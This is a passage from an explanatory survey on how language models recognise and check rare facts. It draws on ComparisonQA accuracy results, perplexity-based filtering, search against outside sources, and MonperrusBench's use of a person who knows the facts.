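A model may recognise a fact that it cannot produce unaided. The best-controlled evidence on rare facts comes from *COMPARISONQA* by Zong, Wang and colleagues (2024). They point out that earlier tests asked different questions about famous and obscure entities, so the questions about obscure ones may also have been harder in other ways. ComparisonQA contains 283,455 questions that each apply to two entities of the same type, such as two universities, one with many facts in DBpedia and one with few. The question has four answer options for each entity. Three researchers checked 200 pairs and found 95.5% of them sound.

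The table gives accuracy in per cent, without examples in the prompt. Random choice would score about 25%.

| Model | Frequent entity | Rare entity | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 93.9 | 85.8 | 8.1 |
| GPT-4o mini | 85.6 | 73.9 | 11.8 |
| Llama 3 8B, instruction-tuned | 80.7 | 69.0 | 11.7 |

Recognition therefore works fairly well on rare entities, but some of this success comes from guessing. If GPT-4o chose at random whenever it did not know, its 85.8% accuracy would mean that it knew 81% of the answers. It can often do better than a random guess because a name or the style of an option reveals the answer, as in Zong and colleagues' example of a question about where the Sydney O-Class Tram operated. They instructed the question-writing model to avoid such clues but acknowledge that some remain.

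In a second round, a correct answer counted only if the model also showed low uncertainty about the correct statement when it was presented without the other options. For the base version of Llama 3 8B, accuracy fell from 75.6% to 65.1% on frequent entities and from 61.0% to 43.7% on rare ones, widening the gap from 14.6 to 21.5 points. This suggests that more of the correct answers about rare entities were guesses. But for open models, uncertainty is measured by perplexity, and an obscure name can raise perplexity even if the model knows the fact, so the names may explain part of the wider gap.

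To check a claim by recognition, someone has to supply alternatives for the model to choose from, such as nearby years for a claimed founding year. The test can show that the model prefers a different answer, but it cannot confirm that the claimed answer is true, because the model may choose it even when every option is false. Models also tend to pick popular wrong options, which is a problem for rare facts.

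### Outside sources

Consulting an outside source is the only one of these checks that does not depend on what the model has learned. Kalai and Vempala recommend using a database of facts, even one built entirely from the training text, because a database can store a monofact exactly. Kalai and colleagues caution that search does not remove the incentive to guess, because a test that scores only accuracy still rewards guessing when the search finds nothing.

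Searches fail most often for the rarest facts. In LLMpedia, for example, the share of claims the evidence could not settle grew with distance from the starting point. Rejecting every unsettled claim would discard many true rare facts, but accepting them all would also admit any invention too obscure for a source to contradict. A useful record therefore separates unsupported claims from false ones and includes the document that supports each accepted claim.

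Sometimes the only adequate source for checking a fact is a person. In *MonperrusBench*, Monperrus (2026) tested 29 models on the facts of his own life, so he could judge their answers without searching for documents. He also tried using models as judges, and the best identified known false statements with an F1 score of 0.93. (F1 combines the share of false statements that a judge flags with the share of flagged statements that are false, and a perfect score is 1.) Checking by a person who knows the facts is dependable even when they are private or poorly documented, but this test covers one life, and each new subject needs another person who knows it equally well.
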